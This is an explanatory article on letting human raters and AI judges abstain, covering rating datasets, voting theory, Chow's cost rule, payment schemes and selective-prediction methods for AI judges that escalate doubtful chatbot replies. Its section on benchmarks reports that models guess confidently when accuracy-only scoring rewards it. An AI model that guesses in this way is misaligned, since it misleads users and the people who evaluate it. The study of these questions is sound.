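The researchers ran the first two tests on existing data. In PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies, they found 44 cases where someone had scored the same reply differently, by at least 15 points. They classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine preference. Because the researchers selected only inconsistent ratings, these numbers don't show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings. The classification also depends on the researchers'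 view of what a person could plausibly care about.

The second test used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful requests to an AI system were, on a scale from 0 to 100. In three pairs of requests, both asked for the same thing in different words. A person's two ratings for a pair were within 15 points of each other in 71 percent of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17 percent. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

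Ghafouri and colleagues also examined whether inconsistent raters change the final labels. They compared how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm, with the variation in random selections of that person's ratings. According to the paper, removing highly inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label on 18.6 percent of prompts and moves average ratings by 13.2 points.

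Both figures probably overstate the effect of removing raters. The 13.2 points are the gap between the average ratings of the more consistent and less consistent halves. If both halves rated about the same number of items, dropping one would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

The flipped labels come from a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the consistent half changed the majority label on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it on 11. If the simulation used all 150 prompts in PluriHarms, 17 flips would be about 11 percent and the two counts together 18.7 percent, so the headline figure may combine them.

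A weakness of this measure is that a rater who carefully separates mild from severe requests about self-harm will look less consistent than one who rates them all 90. This could partly explain why the more consistent raters also gave higher harm ratings.

The study did not test a "can't tell" button, and filtering out inconsistent raters is a poor substitute for one. Filtering removes all of a person's ratings, while a button removes only the items that person chooses to skip. Those skipped items may include few of the inconsistent ratings, since the person who gave the reactor requests 100 and 0 may have felt sure both times. Employers also can't easily hire only consistent raters, because age, education, politics and other traits barely predicted who was inconsistent.

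Ghafouri and colleagues recommend giving raters an "unsure" or "cannot judge" option, tracking how often they use it and not penalizing them for it. Their data support this only indirectly, by showing that some verdicts don't reflect a stable opinion. A developer could test it directly by giving the option to a random half of raters and later asking them for best guesses on the items where they had abstained. If those guesses were less accurate or less stable than other verdicts, the option would be keeping unreliable verdicts out of the data.

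### What rating forms have offered

The 2017 study of film clips gave raters separate buttons for "tie" and "can't tell". Several prominent datasets since then have combined the two options or left both out.

For Llama 2, released in 2023, Meta's raters had to pick one of two answers and then mark how much better it was. The lowest of the four levels was "negligibly better / unsure". A rater who found the answers almost equally good and a rater who understood neither would both choose this level, and their picks still became training data. In one version of the training, Meta trained the reward model to put a wider gap between the two answers' scores when raters had marked a stronger preference. It added no extra gap at the lowest level, so the unsure picks had less influence but were still used.

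Nvidia's HelpSteer2, from 2024, had raters score answers from 0 to 4 on five qualities, including correctness and helpfulness. The scale had no "can't tell" option, so a rater who had no idea whether an answer was correct still had to give it a number.

Its successor, HelpSteer3-Preference, has more than 40,000 comparisons. Three to five raters judged each one on a six-level scale, from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other, with no option for a tie. They also had to justify their choice in a sentence or two, which makes careless guessing more work. The only other option was "Neither response is valid". Raters who couldn't judge a comparison might have been tempted to choose it, even though it means that both answers are invalid. If even one rater chose it, the comparison was removed from the dataset.

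Forced choices can still produce ties in this dataset. Wang and colleagues keep the three ratings that agree most and round their average to the nearest whole number. Suppose one rater marks the first answer as slightly better (−1) and two mark the second as slightly better (+1 each). The average is 0.33, which rounds to 0, so the dataset records a tie that no rater chose. They don't use tied comparisons to train reward models.

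Wang and colleagues credit the raters' agreement score of 0.89, where 1 is perfect, partly to removing outlying ratings and comparisons with strong disagreement, so the score doesn't show that raters were rarely unsure. Most raters came from Scale AI and tended to give clear preferences, while those from Translated, who judged the multilingual items, more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that the suppliers may have trained raters differently, or that the multilingual questions were easier and the answers closer in quality.

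A developer can also reduce the need to abstain by matching raters' expertise to the items they rate. HelpSteer3-Preference required relevant degrees for science questions, work experience for code and fluency for other languages. Assigning the right specialist, when one is available, is better than getting an abstention, but a rater with a chemistry degree still can't judge every chemistry question.

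Training can also correct for the fact that raters sometimes guess. The film-clip study assumed that raters answered at random 10 percent of the time, so that the reward model wouldn't treat every answer as certain. But the assumed rate is the same for easy and hard pairs, and it doesn't identify which answers were guesses.

AI judges can sometimes abstain where the human raters could not. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, let AI judges answer "Cannot assess / not applicable" when scoring answers from HelpSteer2. They left those responses out of the accuracy figures, so each judge's accuracy covers only the items it scored. The option also doesn't separate abstentions from findings that the criterion doesn't apply.

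### When two ratings are both reasonable

A rating form with a "can't tell" button still needs a "Maybe" option for items on which two ratings are defensible. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) proves that forcing raters to choose one of them loses information that no later analysis of the same ratings can recover.

Suppose 100 raters decide whether a comment is toxic. Forty accept only "yes", 30 accept only "no" and 30 find both answers reasonable. If everyone has to choose and the last group splits evenly, the result is 55 yes and 45 no. The result would be the same for a second comment where 55 raters accept only "yes" and 45 accept only "no". But 70 raters accept "yes" for the first comment, and only 55 do for the second. A company that removes comments when at least 60 percent of raters accept "yes" should therefore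 remove the first and keep the second, but it can't tell them apart from the recorded votes.

AI judges also differ in how they settle such cases. When a judge rated a summary's fluency negatively, the estimated chance that it would also have accepted a positive rating ranged from 10 to 53 percent across models. Agreement between an AI judge and human raters under forced choice therefore depends partly on whether they break these ties the same way.

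It is uncertain how much this worsens the choice of an AI judge, because Guerdan and colleagues simulated which ratings people would mark as reasonable, under a range of assumptions, rather than asking them. The real loss depends on how often raters see two reasonable answers, which a developer can estimate by having people rate a small sample in both formats. In the simulations, 100 such items were enough to choose a judge almost as good as the one complete data would have allowed.

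### What abstentions do to a majority vote

Many developers collect several verdicts on each item and keep the majority. An abstention then changes how much the other raters' votes count. Take three raters, one of whom is right 90 percent of the time and the other two 55 percent. If they err independently, the majority is right with probability

$$0.9 \times (1 - 0.45^2) + 0.1 \times 0.55^2 \approx 0.75.$$

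If the two weaker raters abstain, accuracy rises to 90 percent. When they vote, they overrule the expert's correct verdict on 18 percent of items and correct the expert's mistake on only 3 percent. Two raters of equal accuracy would each have to be right more than 75 percent of the time for their votes to improve on this expert's verdicts.

Abstaining makes a group's verdict less accurate when the raters are equally good. If five raters are each right 70 percent of the time, their majority is right about 84 percent of the time. If two of them abstain for reasons unrelated to how well they can judge the item, that drops to 78 percent. A rater who is right only 70 percent of the time may feel too unsure to vote, but that vote is still useful evidence.

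The result changes again if the same five raters can tell which items they know. Suppose each is right 90 percent of the time on half the items and flips a coin on the other half, and the items they don't know differ from rater to rater. Each rater still averages 70 percent, and the majority under forced choice is still right 84 percent of the time. If all five abstain exactly when they would have flipped a coin, the majority is right about 92 percent of the time, even if a coin settles ties and items without votes. Which items raters abstain on matters more than how often they abstain.

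A developer who knows each rater's accuracy can get the benefit without abstentions by weighting votes. For independent raters and two equally likely answers, the best weight for a rater with accuracy $p$ is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. That gives the expert a weight of 2.2 and the weaker raters 0.2 each, so the expert's vote always decides the result. But these weights usually reflect a rater's average accuracy, and the rater may be the only one who knows that a particular item is unfamiliar.

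All these figures assume that raters make mistakes independently. If raters share a misconception, extra votes add much less. The same caution applies when AI judges all agree.

### The swing voter's curse

The economists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer explained in 1996 why people might abstain even when voting takes no effort. In their model, some voters know which option is better and others don't. An uninformed vote only matters when the result is otherwise close, and then it may cancel or override an informed vote. Feddersen and Pesendorfer called this the swing voter's curse. Uninformed voters who want the better option to win should therefore abstain. But if some people will back one side whatever the facts, uninformed voters can help by voting for the other side to offset them.

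Whether this advice holds for a rater depends on what the other raters do. The table continues the example of the expert and the two weaker raters, with a coin flip to settle ties.

| Weaker raters who vote | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|
| Both | 75% |
| One | 72.5% |
| Neither | 90% |

The group is right 90 percent of the time if both weaker raters abstain, 75 percent if both vote, and 72.5 percent if only one votes. Each weaker rater should therefore abstain only if the other does. Raters who work alone can't coordinate this, so the guidelines have to set a common standard for when to abstain.

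Laboratory experiments partly support the theory. When Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey (2010) gave only some members of a group information, the uninformed members mostly abstained and tended to offset votes that the experimenters had fixed for one side. In Morton and Tyran (2011), people with weaker information often made the mistake in the example of the five equal raters, leaving the decision to better-informed members even when the group would have done better if everyone had voted.

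Großer and Seebauer (2016) found the opposite mistake. Participants could buy information before voting, and many who bought none voted anyway, although they were free to abstain. People bought information more often when they had to vote. If raters behave the same way, forced choice has an advantage, because some of them will read more carefully when they can't abstain. Knowing when to abstain was also easier in the experiments than it is in rating work, because participants knew how good their information was, while raters have to estimate it.

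### When an "unsure" option is worth its cost

An abstention costs the developer money if they have to pay for it and then hire another rater. In simulations for *Multi-object Classification via Crowdsourcing with a Reject Option* (2016), groups of workers who could skip small tasks did better than groups who had to answer every one and were decided by majority vote. This is unsurprising, since the simulated workers answered at random when they didn't know and couldn't skip.

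Ding and Zhou worked out when an "unsure" option saves money even if each abstention costs as much as a label. In their model, each worker has a fixed chance of being right, and the average over all workers is $\mu$. The number of workers needed for a reliable majority is then roughly proportional to

$$\frac{1}{(2\mu - 1)^2} \quad \text{without the option, and} \quad \frac{1}{\eta\,(2T - 1)^2} \quad \text{with it,}$$

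where $T$ is the accuracy below which workers should choose "unsure" and $\eta$ is the share of workers at or above it. The second formula assumes that workers know how accurate they are. Ding and Zhou also analyse the more realistic case in which confidence only partly matches accuracy, which makes the savings smaller.

Suppose workers are right 60 percent of the time on average, but a quarter of them are right at least 80 percent of the time. If everyone below 80 percent chooses "unsure", the relative cost falls from 25 to about 11. But suppose instead that all workers are right between 68 and 72 percent of the time, with an average of 70 percent. If the lower half chooses "unsure", the relative cost doubles from 6.25 to 12.5, because half the budget pays for abstentions and the remaining labels are hardly better.

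Ding and Zhou tested the option only on simulated workers, whose average accuracy was 52 percent. The option reduced the number of workers needed, most of all when their abilities varied widely. Trained raters should be well over 52 percent accurate and closer to each other in ability, so the reduction would probably be smaller. However, their model assumes that each worker is equally accurate on every item, so it leaves out the raters who have the most use for a "can't tell" button, such as those who know a lot about medicine and nothing about tax law.

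## When abstaining is the better choice, and how to reward it

Ding and Zhou assume a given accuracy threshold below which workers should choose "unsure". To set that threshold, a developer has to decide how bad an abstention is compared with a wrong verdict. In 1970, C. K. Chow published the classic rule for setting such a threshold. It was written for pattern-recognition systems that could reject an input instead of classifying it, but it applies equally to raters and AI judges.

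### Chow's rule

Suppose a correct verdict costs nothing, a wrong one costs 1 and an abstention costs $c$. The judge thinks that the most likely verdict is right with probability $p$. Giving that verdict costs $1 - p$ on average, while abstaining always costs $c$. The judge should therefore abstain when

$$1 - p > c, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p < 1 - c.$$

If asking a second rater is a tenth as bad as an error, the judge should give a verdict only when at least 90 percent sure. If it is three tenths as bad, 70 percent is enough. When there are only two possible verdicts, the more likely one has at least a 50 percent chance of being right, so a judge should never abstain if $c$, the loss from asking relative to the loss from an error, is above 0.5.

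Researchers choose a value of $c$ whenever they choose a metric, often without noticing. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, note that overall accuracy counts an abstention as an error ($c = 1$), while the share of wrong answers counts it as a correct answer ($c = 0$). Accuracy minus the share of wrong answers scores an abstention halfway between the two ($c = 0.5$).

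In their example, one model answers 5 percent of questions and gets 99 percent of those right, while another answers 80 percent and gets 90 percent right. The cautious model gets only 0.05 percent of all questions wrong, compared with 8 percent for the other, but it also gets only about 5 percent right, compared with 72 percent. Under Chow's costs, the cautious model is better only if the cost of an abstention is less than about 0.11.

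### When one mistake is worse than the other

In oversight, the two possible mistakes are rarely equally bad. Suppose an AI judge screens a chatbot's replies, with a loss of 10 for passing a harmful reply, 1 for blocking a good one and 0.5 for escalating to a person. If $h$ is the probability that the reply is harmful, the average losses are as follows.

| Decision | Average cost | If $h$ = 2% | If $h$ = 20% | If $h$ = 70% |
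|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | $10h$ | 0.2 | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Block | $1 - h$ | 0.98 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Escalate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Passing a reply has a lower expected loss than escalating it when $10h < 0.5$, so the judge should pass replies with less than a 5 percent chance of harm. Blocking has a lower expected loss than escalating when $1 - h < 0.5$, so the judge should block replies with more than a 50 percent chance of harm. It should abstain on the rest and escalate them.

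The judge therefore needs 95 percent confidence that a reply is safe to pass it, but only 50 percent confidence that it is harmful to block it. Using a single confidence threshold for both verdicts would cause avoidable losses. With a threshold of 80 percent, the judge would pass replies with a 15 percent chance of harm, at an average loss of 1.5 each. It would also escalate replies with a 70 percent chance of harm, although the average loss from blocking them is only 0.3.

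If the judge can't escalate, it should pass replies with less than a 9 percent chance of harm and block the rest. At 9 percent, passing and blocking each have an average loss of about 0.91. Escalating is never the better choice if it adds a greater loss than that.

### An AI judge whose best setting depends on the price

*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) used Chow's costs to compare settings of the same AI judge, Qwen3.6-27B. The judge had to pick the better of two answers on 40 items with a known right choice. Each decision combined four votes, from two wordings of the instructions, each with the answers shown in both orders. The system abstained unless one answer got more votes than any other outcome.

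The researchers varied the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's replies. Lowering it from 1 to 0 reduced wrong decisions by 12.8 percentage points and increased abstentions by 14.7 points. The average cost therefore changed by

$$-0.128 + 0.147c.$$

Temperature 0 gives a lower overall penalty than temperature 1 if the penalty for an abstention is below 0.872, and a higher one if it is above. This break-even point is a rough estimate. After allowing for chance, Feng and colleagues found clear support for temperature 0 only when the penalty for an abstention was below 0.165.

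The break-even point is also above 0.5, where Chow's rule recommends a coin flip over an abstention. When Feng and colleagues settled two-to-two votes with a coin flip, temperature 0 raised accuracy by an estimated 8 points, whereas without the coin flip it lowered accuracy by 2. Neither change was clearly different from zero, but a later analysis of 240 items found a gain of 2.9 points with coin flips, which was clearly different from zero. An operator who can settle ties this way probably has no reason to prefer temperature 1, however heavily abstentions are penalized.

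The additional abstentions came from a bias towards whichever answer the judge saw first. Since each answer came first in two of the four votes, a judge that always picked the first one produced a tie. This explains 905 of the 929 two-to-two ties at temperature 0 across five datasets. The ties still indicate doubt, because the tie rate rose by 37 points on items where the judge had shown little preference at temperature 1, but by less than 1 point where it had clearly preferred the right answer.

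### Turning the rule into a score

Raters and AI judges don't pay for the harm that their mistakes cause, so the operator has to build the costs into their score or pay. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $L$ points and an abstention earns $a$. A judge who is right with probability $p$ can expect $p - L(1 - p)$ points from giving a verdict. That is more than $a$ when

$$p > \frac{a + L}{1 + L}.$$

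| Penalty $L$ | Points for abstaining $a$ | Give a verdict when more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% sure |
| 0 | 0.2 | 20% sure |
| 1 | 0 | 50% sure |
| 3 | 0 | 75% sure |
| 3 | 0.2 | 80% sure |
| 9 | 0 | 90% sure |

The top row is plain accuracy. A guess with a 1 percent chance of being right adds 0.01 points on average, while an abstention adds nothing, so a judge should never abstain if the goal is the highest score. Giving 0.2 points for an abstention changes this only for questions with many possible answers. For a choice between A and B, a blind guess is right half the time, so abstaining can raise the expected score only if the threshold is above 50 percent.

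Exams have long penalized wrong answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) lists India's JEE and NEET entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT among its examples. On a five-option question worth one point, a quarter-point penalty for a wrong answer makes a blind guess worth zero on average.

But students can respond differently to the same penalty. A student who can rule out two of the five options gains 0.17 points on average by guessing among the other three. A bold student guesses, while a cautious one with the same knowledge may leave the question blank and miss that gain. Mondak had the same concern about knowledge surveys. A penalty reduces the bold student's advantage but doesn't remove it.

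### Paying raters who abstain

Rewarding abstentions also encourages the shirking that Ding and Zhou warn of. Suppose a rater who reads an item carefully will be 90 percent sure of the verdict, and that a correct verdict earns 1 point while a mistake loses 3. Reading and answering then earns 0.6 points on average. If an abstention earns nothing, the rater has a good reason to read. If it earns 0.5, reading adds only 0.1 points, and a rater who would rather avoid the effort than gain 0.1 points will abstain without reading.

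An employer could keep $a$ at zero and rely on penalties, but crowdsourcing platforms don't let employers fine workers. The employer could instead pay the full rate for a correct answer, a share $T$ of it for an abstention and nothing for a mistake. This gives the right threshold, $T$, but a worker who abstains on everything still earns a share $T$ of the maximum, so a stricter threshold raises the pay for doing no work.

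Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, found a payment rule that greatly reduces this problem. The employer mixes a few check questions with known answers into the task. In one version, with three check questions and a confidence threshold of 50 percent, the reward starts at 10 cents and doubles with every correct answer to a check question. "I'm not sure" leaves it unchanged, and a wrong answer reduces it to zero. If a worker has probability $p$ of being right, answering multiplies the expected reward by $2p$, so it raises the expected reward only when $p$ is above 0.5. For any other threshold $T$, a correct answer multiplies the reward by $1/T$.

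A worker who gets everything right earns 80 cents. The table shows what a worker who abstains on everything would earn with that maximum.

| Threshold and number of check questions | Separate pay for each answer | Shah and Zhou's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, three questions | 40 cents | 10 cents |
| 75%, three questions | 60 cents | 34 cents |
| 75%, ten questions | 60 cents | 4.5 cents |

Losing everything over one mistake seems harsh, but Shah and Zhou prove that it follows from a much milder condition: workers who get every check question they attempt wrong should earn nothing. At a confidence of exactly $T$, a worker must expect the same pay from answering and abstaining. For each check question, whatever happens on the others, the payments must therefore satisfy

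$$T \times \text{pay if right} + (1 - T) \times \text{pay if wrong} = \text{pay if abstaining}.$$

A worker who gets one check question wrong and abstains on another is paid zero, because the only attempted answer is wrong. The right side of the equation for the skipped question is then zero. Since pay can't be negative, both payments on the left must also be zero. A worker with one wrong and one right answer therefore also gets nothing, and the same argument extends to any number of questions.

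Shah and Zhou tested the rule on Mechanical Turk in nine tasks, from labelling images to transcribing speech. For each task, 35 workers had no "I'm not sure" option and earned a fixed amount per correct answer, while another 35 had the option and were paid under the new rule. Those with the option made far fewer mistakes on the questions they answered, at a similar or lower total cost. Majority votes were also more accurate in most comparisons on multiple-choice tasks, often with less than half the errors.

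Because the experiment introduced the option to abstain and the payment rule together, it can't show how much each contributed. Shah and Zhou call the results preliminary and doubt that workers fully understood the rule after a handful of tasks. They don't expect moderate changes in the payment amounts to make much difference. The workers seem to have abstained sensibly, but probably not because they calculated a threshold.

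The rule also needs check questions with a right answer, so it could work for raters who look for errors in a proof, but not for raters who say which of two poems they prefer.

### Do benchmarks teach models to guess?

Kalai and colleagues argue that language models make things up partly because developers select and tune them for high scores on tests that reward guessing. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses an AI judge to grade replies from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, the judge would probably give "I don't know" a 3 or 4 because it doesn't help the user, but give a fair reply with factual errors a 5 or 6.

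Their proposed remedy is to put the penalty in the question itself. For a threshold $t$, the instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, because a mistake costs $t/(1-t)$ points. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50 percent, 3 for 75 percent and 9 for 90 percent. (The 2025 paper misprints the second figure as 2.)

The follow-up, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tested the idea on 4,326 factual questions. Two OpenAI models answered them once with no scoring rule and once with the instruction that only correct answers counted.

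| Model and instructions | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, no rule | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, no rule | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, only correct answers count | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, only correct answers count | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without a stated scoring rule, o4-mini scored higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, even though it made nearly four times as many mistakes. When GPT-5-mini was told that wrong answers carried no penalty, it answered almost everything and overtook o4-mini. Only about 9 percent of its additional answers were right, so most of its earlier abstentions had been sensible.

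Kalai and colleagues also gave four leading models of the time (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) different rewards for abstaining. All four abstained more when the reward was higher, but not enough. With rewards equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9 points, each scored below zero, so it would have done better if it had abstained on every question.

Accuracy scores can discourage caution. In one test, each model answered twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. This lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71 to 61 percent, but raised its score from 0.43 to 0.52 when each mistake carried a one-point penalty. A developer who reports only accuracy therefore has a reason not to use this method.

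Models also have their own threshold when they aren't given one. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Google's Gemma 27B answered unless its confidence was below about 39 percent. By the scoring formula, this would be the right threshold if the penalty for a mistake were about 0.6 points. When the researchers told it to use higher thresholds, it abstained more.

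These experiments changed a model's instructions rather than its training, so they don't show that benchmarks caused the habit of guessing. Zhang and colleagues examined training directly with TruthRL, a method that gives a model 1 point for a correct answer and takes away 1 for a wrong one. They trained three small open models separately with abstention rewards of 0.5, 0 and −0.5 points, for which the best confidence thresholds for answering are 75, 50 and 25 percent.

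The models should have answered many more questions as the reward for abstaining fell. But in eight of nine combinations of model and question set, the share they answered varied by less than 5 percentage points. In the ninth, Llama 3.1 answered fewer questions, going from 46 percent when abstaining earned half a point to 38 percent when it lost half a point.

Zhang and colleagues got better results by training the models only to answer correctly and using a separate confidence estimate to withhold doubtful answers. At the same coverage, their best version made fewer errors than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, by 1.5 points on average. This weakens the case against training for accuracy, as long as something outside the model filters its guesses. The objection to accuracy still applies to scores on public leaderboards, where nobody filters the guesses.

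All these tests concern models that answer factual questions. An AI judge asked whether a proof is correct faces a similar choice, but its abstentions can also come from quirks such as the order of the answers, as they did with Feng and colleagues' judge.

### When the rule gives bad advice

Chow's rule assumes that the operator knows the penalty for each outcome. Kalai and colleagues admit that the ideal penalty would reflect the likely harm, which depends on the question and the user, and they settle for a somewhat arbitrary one. An arbitrary penalty is good enough for comparing models, but a judge that screens real replies needs better estimates. If the penalty for passing a harmful reply is 100 instead of 10, the judge in the earlier example should pass only replies with less than a 0.5 percent chance of harm. The threshold for blocking stays at 50 percent, so the penalty for the worst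 mistake needs the most careful estimate.

The expected loss from escalating also varies, because the person who takes over can be wrong. Suppose that person's time adds a loss of 0.3, and that they misjudge 10 percent of both harmful and good replies. Escalating then has an expected loss of $0.4 + 0.9h$. The judge should escalate only when the probability of harm is between about 4 and 32 percent, rather than between 5 and 50. Above 32 percent, blocking the reply immediately has a lower expected loss than escalating and risking that the person passes it.

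The rule also depends on judges knowing how likely they are to be right. If a judge puts the chance of harm at 4 percent when it is really 12 percent, it will pass the reply at an average loss of 1.2, although escalating would have meant a loss of only 0.5. An operator who doesn't trust a judge's stated confidence can use items with known answers to find a threshold that keeps errors below a chosen rate. People know their own confidence only roughly, which is one reason Shah and Zhou ask workers to choose between a few levels instead of giving a percentage.

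Finally, the scoring formula applies only to judges who care only about their average score. Suppose a worker has reached 40 cents under Shah and Zhou's rule and is 60 percent sure of the next answer. Answering is worth 48 cents on average, but the worker may prefer a certain 40. Shah and Zhou reply that such gambles even out for people who do dozens of small tasks a day. This argument is less convincing for workers who fear for their approval rating, like those in Brown and Pope's study, because a mistake can lose them future work as well as the bonus. An AI judge may have aims other than its score, and in a debate the points for an abstention also affect the debaters, who may prefer a draw to a loss.

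An operator can test whether a judge follows the rule by giving it the same items with different penalties. If it follows the rule, it should abstain more as the penalty rises, and its remaining verdicts should be right more often than each threshold requires. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. It tests how the judge responds to higher penalties, rather than how confident it says it is.

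## Setting a confidence threshold for an AI judge

Chow's rule requires a penalty for each outcome and a judge whose stated confidence can be trusted. An operator who has neither can still choose a threshold by trying the judge on items with known verdicts. In this approach, which machine-learning researchers call selective prediction, the judge gives a verdict and a confidence score for every item, and a program withholds every verdict whose score falls below the threshold. The system can therefore abstain even if the judge would never do so unprompted.

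### The curve of error against coverage

Suppose an AI judge has compared ten pairs of answers, and a person has marked the better answer in each pair. The table lists the judge's verdicts from most to least confident. The last two columns show what happens if the operator sets the threshold at a given row's confidence.

| Confidence | Verdict | Coverage | Errors among accepted verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
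| 0.98 | Right | 10% | 0% |
| 0.96 | Right | 20% | 0% |
| 0.93 | Right | 30% | 0% |
| 0.90 | Right | 40% | 0% |
| 0.86 | Wrong | 50% | 20% |
| 0.81 | Right | 60% | 17% |
| 0.74 | Right | 70% | 14% |
| 0.66 | Wrong | 80% | 25% |
| 0.58 | Right | 90% | 22% |
| 0.53 | Wrong | 100% | 30% |

With a threshold of 0.90, the system accepts four verdicts and all are right. With 0.74, it accepts seven and one is wrong. Plotting the last column against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. The error rate usually rises with coverage, but not at every step. Here it decreases as coverage goes from 50 to 70 percent, because the next two verdicts after the wrong one at 0.86 are right.

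El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, gave the trade-off between risk and coverage its name. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, then showed how to pick a threshold for a deep neural network so that its error rate stays below a chosen limit with high probability. On the ImageNet collection of photographs, their system could guarantee an error rate of 2 percent with 99.9 percent probability while still classifying almost 60 percent of the images. (It counted as right if the correct label was among its top five.)

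The curve depends only on the order of the scores. If the judge in the table had ranked its seven right verdicts above its three wrong ones, it could have covered 70 percent of the items without an error. Halving every score would change nothing if the operator also halved the threshold. An overconfident judge can therefore still be useful if its wrong verdicts have lower scores than its right ones. But Rabanser (2025) points out in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* that recalibration can't fix a bad ranking if it keeps the scores in the same order.

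*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways for an operator to choose a point on the curve. The operator can set a maximum error rate and maximize coverage, or set the coverage and minimize the error rate. The second suits a team that can check only a fixed number of abstained items a day. Recent work on AI judges mostly sets a maximum error rate.

### Why the threshold needs a safety margin

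The judge in the example made no mistakes above 0.90, but the four verdicts in that range are weak evidence for setting the threshold there. A judge that is wrong 10 percent of the time still has about a 12 percent chance of getting 20 verdicts in a row right. That chance drops below 10 percent only at 22 verdicts.

If an operator picks the lowest threshold at which the labelled items show an acceptable error rate, the true error rate will be too high about half the time, even with a large sample. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, tested this method with GPT-4-turbo as the judge of chatbot answers, aiming for 85 percent agreement with people. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the judge reached the target on new items only 54 percent of the time.

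The usual remedy is to allow fewer errors on the labelled items than the limit alone would permit. Suppose the limit is 10 percent and the judge has accepted 200 labelled items. Without a margin, the operator would tolerate 20 errors. To be 90 percent confident that the true error rate is at most 10 percent, the operator can tolerate only 14 errors, and to be 95 percent confident, only 12.

### Trust or Escalate

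Jung and colleagues began by testing which confidence signals work for an AI judge. The simplest is the probability that the model assigns to its chosen verdict. Another is to ask the model for a number. Both made judges look far more reliable than they were, so the researchers developed a signal they call simulated annotators:

1. Show the model five comparisons together with one person's choices, and ask it to predict that person's choice on the new item.
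2. Repeat this with the examples of four other people.
3. Average the five sets of probabilities. The answer with the higher average is the verdict, and the average is the confidence.

The table shows results on AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot comparisons. The ranking score is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50 percent is no better than guessing.

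| Confidence signal | GPT-4-turbo: gap between confidence and accuracy | GPT-4-turbo: ranking score | Mistral-7B: ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the verdict | 21.7 points | 64.2% | 45.7% |
| Confidence stated by the model | 21.5 points | 55.0% | 49.0% |
| Simulated annotators | 9.5 points | 72.3% | 63.2% |

It is less clear whether the method works by imitating real people's preferences. When the researchers replaced the choices in the examples with random ones, GPT-4-turbo's ranking score on AlpacaEval was still 70.5 percent, so most of the gain didn't depend on what anyone had preferred. But on summaries of Reddit posts, real choices improved the ranking, while random ones barely did.

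The second part of the method is a cascade. Mistral-7B, the cheapest judge, evaluates each item first. If its confidence is below its threshold, the item goes to GPT-3.5-turbo and then, if necessary, to GPT-4-turbo. The system abstains only if no judge's confidence reaches its threshold.

To set a judge's threshold, the researchers start with a very strict one and lower it step by step. At each step they calculate how high the true rate of disagreement with people could plausibly be, given the labelled items, and they stop before this upper bound exceeds the limit $\alpha$. They set each later judge's threshold using only the labelled items that the earlier judges passed on. The resulting guarantee is

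$$P(\text{verdict matches the human label} \mid \text{the system accepts the verdict}) \geq 1 - \alpha,$$

and it holds with probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the random choice of labelled items. The researchers set $\delta$ to 10 percent, so up to one operator in ten could draw an unlucky set of labelled items and end up with a threshold that is too low. The three judges share this allowance, which makes each one's margin wider.

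They used 500 labelled items for the summaries and for votes from Chatbot Arena, and 392 for Auto-J, a smaller benchmark that also allows ties.

| Data | Target agreement | Coverage | Random splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% |
| Auto-J | 80% | 42.6% | 90.2% |

Without abstaining, GPT-4-turbo agreed with people on about 78 percent of the Chatbot Arena items and 63 percent of the Auto-J items. Current models are much stronger and would probably reach higher coverage, but the procedure for setting the threshold would be the same.

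On Chatbot Arena, the two cheaper judges gave 82 percent of the accepted verdicts. The full system still cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4-turbo once about every item, because each judge has to answer five times per item. With one simulated annotator, the cost fell to about two thirds of GPT-4-turbo's, and coverage dropped by 2 points. When the target was 80 percent agreement, a cascade without GPT-4-turbo covered 68 percent of the items at an eighth of the cost.

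### SCOPE

If a judge favours whichever answer comes first, as the one that Feng and colleagues tested often did, and sees each pair only once, it can be very confident for no good reason. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, deal with this by asking about each pair twice, with the answers swapped, and averaging the two probabilities that answer A is better. They then turn the average $\bar{p}$ into an entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

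$$s = -\left[\bar{p} \ln \bar{p} + (1 - \bar{p}) \ln (1 - \bar{p})\right].$$

The entropy is near 0 when the judge clearly prefers one answer and reaches its maximum of 0.69 when the average is an even split. In all three examples below, the judge is 95 percent sure of A when A comes first.

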